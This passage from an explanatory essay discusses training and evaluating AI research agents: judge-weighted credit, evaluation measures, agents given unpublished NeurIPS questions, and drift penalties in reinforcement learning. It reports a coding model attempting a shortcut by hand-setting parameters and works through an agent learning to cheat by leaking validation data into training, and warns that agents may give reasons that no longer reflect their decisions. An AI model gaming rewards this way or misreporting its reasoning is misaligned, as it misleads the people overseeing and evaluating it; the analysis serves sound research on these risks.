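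### Dividing credit between the steps

A single score for a long project doesn't show which steps contributed to it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* addresses this by having the judge divide the credit among the agent's turns. The tasks come from 100 well-known papers. The agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a small share of a GPU to run an experiment that reproduces the figure.

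The rubric covers both the result and the process. The criteria for the result are how closely the figure matches the original and whether it supports the paper's claim. The rubric also covers whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, whether the agent used its computing time well, and whether it acted with integrity.

The judge also gives each turn k a weight wₖ. If nₖ is the number of tokens in that turn, the weights satisfy

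Σₖ wₖnₖ = Σₖ nₖ

so they redistribute the credit without increasing it. For example, suppose an agent writes 100 tokens to summarize the paper, 100 to choose an experiment and 200 to format the plot. If the weights are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, the left side is 50 + 250 + 100, which equals the 400 tokens on the right. In an attempt that scores above average, training then strengthens each token of the choice five times as much as the others. In one that scores below average, the choice receives most of the blame.

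This combines process supervision with an outcome reward. But the judge assigns the weights after seeing how the attempt ended, so it could credit a lucky decision. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to judge a step by what was knowable at the time.

The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding model, GPT-5.5. In one training task, the coding model tried to set a small network's parameters by hand instead of training the network. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. The shortcut might still have earned a reward based only on the figure.

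Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training data. These scores may favor Faraday because it was trained with rewards from the same rubric-based judging. Human experts also compared the agents in 41 cases where the judge had given Faraday a large lead, and they preferred Faraday in 29. This supports the judge's scores in such cases, but it doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

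### How would one know which method works?

Each of these training methods does best on the measure it is trained to improve, so a fair comparison needs a measure that favors none of them. There are four main candidates for it.

| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the recorded actions | Only the records | Depends on wording and habits |
| Next-decision match | Records and a judge | Penalizes better decisions |
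| Executed results | Running the experiments | Needs a measurable goal |
| Expert review | Hours or days of expert time | Experts disagree |

The leaf project illustrates the weakness of the next-decision match. Suppose a different researcher had increased dropout after it failed, and validation accuracy had stayed at 72%. The table scores three predictions against that decision on the 0-to-4 scale from ResearchTrails. The accuracies are invented.

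| Predicted decision | Match | Accuracy if carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Increase dropout by a different amount | 4 | 72% |
| Remove dropout | 2 | 71% |
| Inspect the misclassified photographs and fix the cause | 0 | 80% |

Scoring a model's predicted decision by how closely it matches the researcher's recorded one can give the best decision the lowest score. Using this score as a reward would then train the model to avoid that decision, and behavior cloning on the same record would also make it less likely. If researchers usually choose well, the score might still reflect quality on average. A developer could test this by carrying out both the predicted and the recorded decision in a few dozen projects.

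A match score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts would agree. In the replication study, experts ranked the same attempts, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.30, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between the judge's rankings and the experts' was 0.19. If there were no ties, two experts put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and the judge and the experts did so for about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers chose tasks on which two versions of their judge disagreed, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks.

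Experts also disagree about which papers to publish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

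These experts judged finished work. Experts probably agree less about what to do next in an unfinished project, but nobody appears to have measured this for ResearchTrails. A developer could ask researchers to predict the next decision in 100 projects they hadn't worked on, which would cost $2,500 at the $25 per answer assumed earlier. The small trained model's score of 1.51 out of 4 would be close to human agreement if the researchers averaged 1.8, but far below it if they averaged 3.

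Scoring an agent on its experimental results avoids disagreements about taste, but the score depends on both the idea and how well the agent carries it out. Garikaparthi and colleagues removed the main method from each of five recent papers' code and asked agents to beat the remaining methods. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own method. The team then gave the agent a short description of the idea that had worked in the paper. On two tasks, the agent implemented the idea but still scored below the remaining methods. An evaluator who saw only these scores might have wrongly concluded that the idea was bad.

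### Giving agents an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues used expert review to test whether agents can do research without a fixed score to improve. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from the data it was given before. An agent worked on each question and wrote a paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed as a conference submission.

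The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credits, and web access. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first approaches. But the agents then rejected promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and settled on weaker ones.

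The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked to design offered no advantage, and never tried a fundamentally different approach in the remaining 110 hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

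Scoring only how well the agents' first few decisions matched the researchers' would probably have missed these failures, because the agents started out much as the researchers had. To find out whether an imitator has learned research judgment, developers should also test what it does after several disappointing results.

The study has serious limitations. It covers only two questions. The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, members of the team write that they would like to include "adversarial collaborators" in future evaluations.

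Most of the same problems appeared when one of the experiments was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. That agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Stronger models have since appeared, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

Records of human research might help with these failures, since researchers' logs contain decisions to run a larger test, return to an earlier idea or start again. But the study doesn't show that imitation would fix them. The study also gives some reason to think rewards could work, because an AI reviewer that recognizes bad research could help train an agent to do better. Both papers were poor, however, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

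### Combining imitation with rewards

Developers can combine the two approaches, most commonly by cloning first and then applying reinforcement learning. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo, and Lu and colleagues did it with research ideas.

Ought describes a more cautious combination for business decisions. The system imitates actions that people chose in advance, and when several actions look about equally good, a separate model predicts their long-term results. In research, an imitator could propose five experiments, a researcher could remove the unreasonable ones, and a predictor could choose among the rest. The prediction would affect only the choice among experiments the researcher had already accepted.

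Another method is to penalize the agent for drifting from the human policy during reinforcement learning. Write π_H for the policy learned from researchers, π for the agent's new policy and r(a) for the reward for action a. For a single decision, training maximizes

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log[π(a) / π_H(a)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the agent has moved from the human policy π_H, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π_H(a) × exp(r(a)/β), so an action that researchers rarely take needs a much higher reward to become common.

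In the leaf project, the imitator inspects the misclassified photographs with probability 0.10. Suppose there is also a way to cheat, which is to add the validation photographs to the training set. This raises validation accuracy without making the model any better at recognizing diseases. The imitator does this with probability 0.0001, because researchers almost never do. If inspection earns a reward of 1, cheating earns 1.2 and everything else earns 0, the agent ends up with these probabilities:

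| Penalty β | Inspect the photographs | Cheat | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.07% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

The agent only imitates the researchers when the penalty is very large, and almost always cheats when it is very small. With a penalty in between, it learns to make the better decision more often than the researchers did while rarely cheating. The right size for the penalty, β, depends on how much more the reward favors cheating than honest work, which the developer usually doesn't know.

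The penalty can also reduce legitimate gains. When Goel and colleagues trained their smaller model with a stronger grader, it satisfied 23.3% of the rubric items with a drift penalty and 29.7% without one. They noticed no gaming without the penalty. But they measured drift from an ordinary language model, so the result doesn't show how well it would work to penalize drift from a model trained on researchers' decisions.

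Any training on a final score can also make an agent that learned by imitation harder to oversee. Stuhlmüller and Byun warn that optimizing a whole system for one metric changes what its parts do, until people can no longer interpret them separately. A research agent might keep giving the same kinds of reasons for its decisions after the reward has changed how it makes them.

A drift penalty slows this change, but it also preserves the researchers' blind spots. If the human probability of an action is zero, as with trying pH 3 in the chemists' case, the formula also gives the agent zero probability of taking it, whatever the reward.
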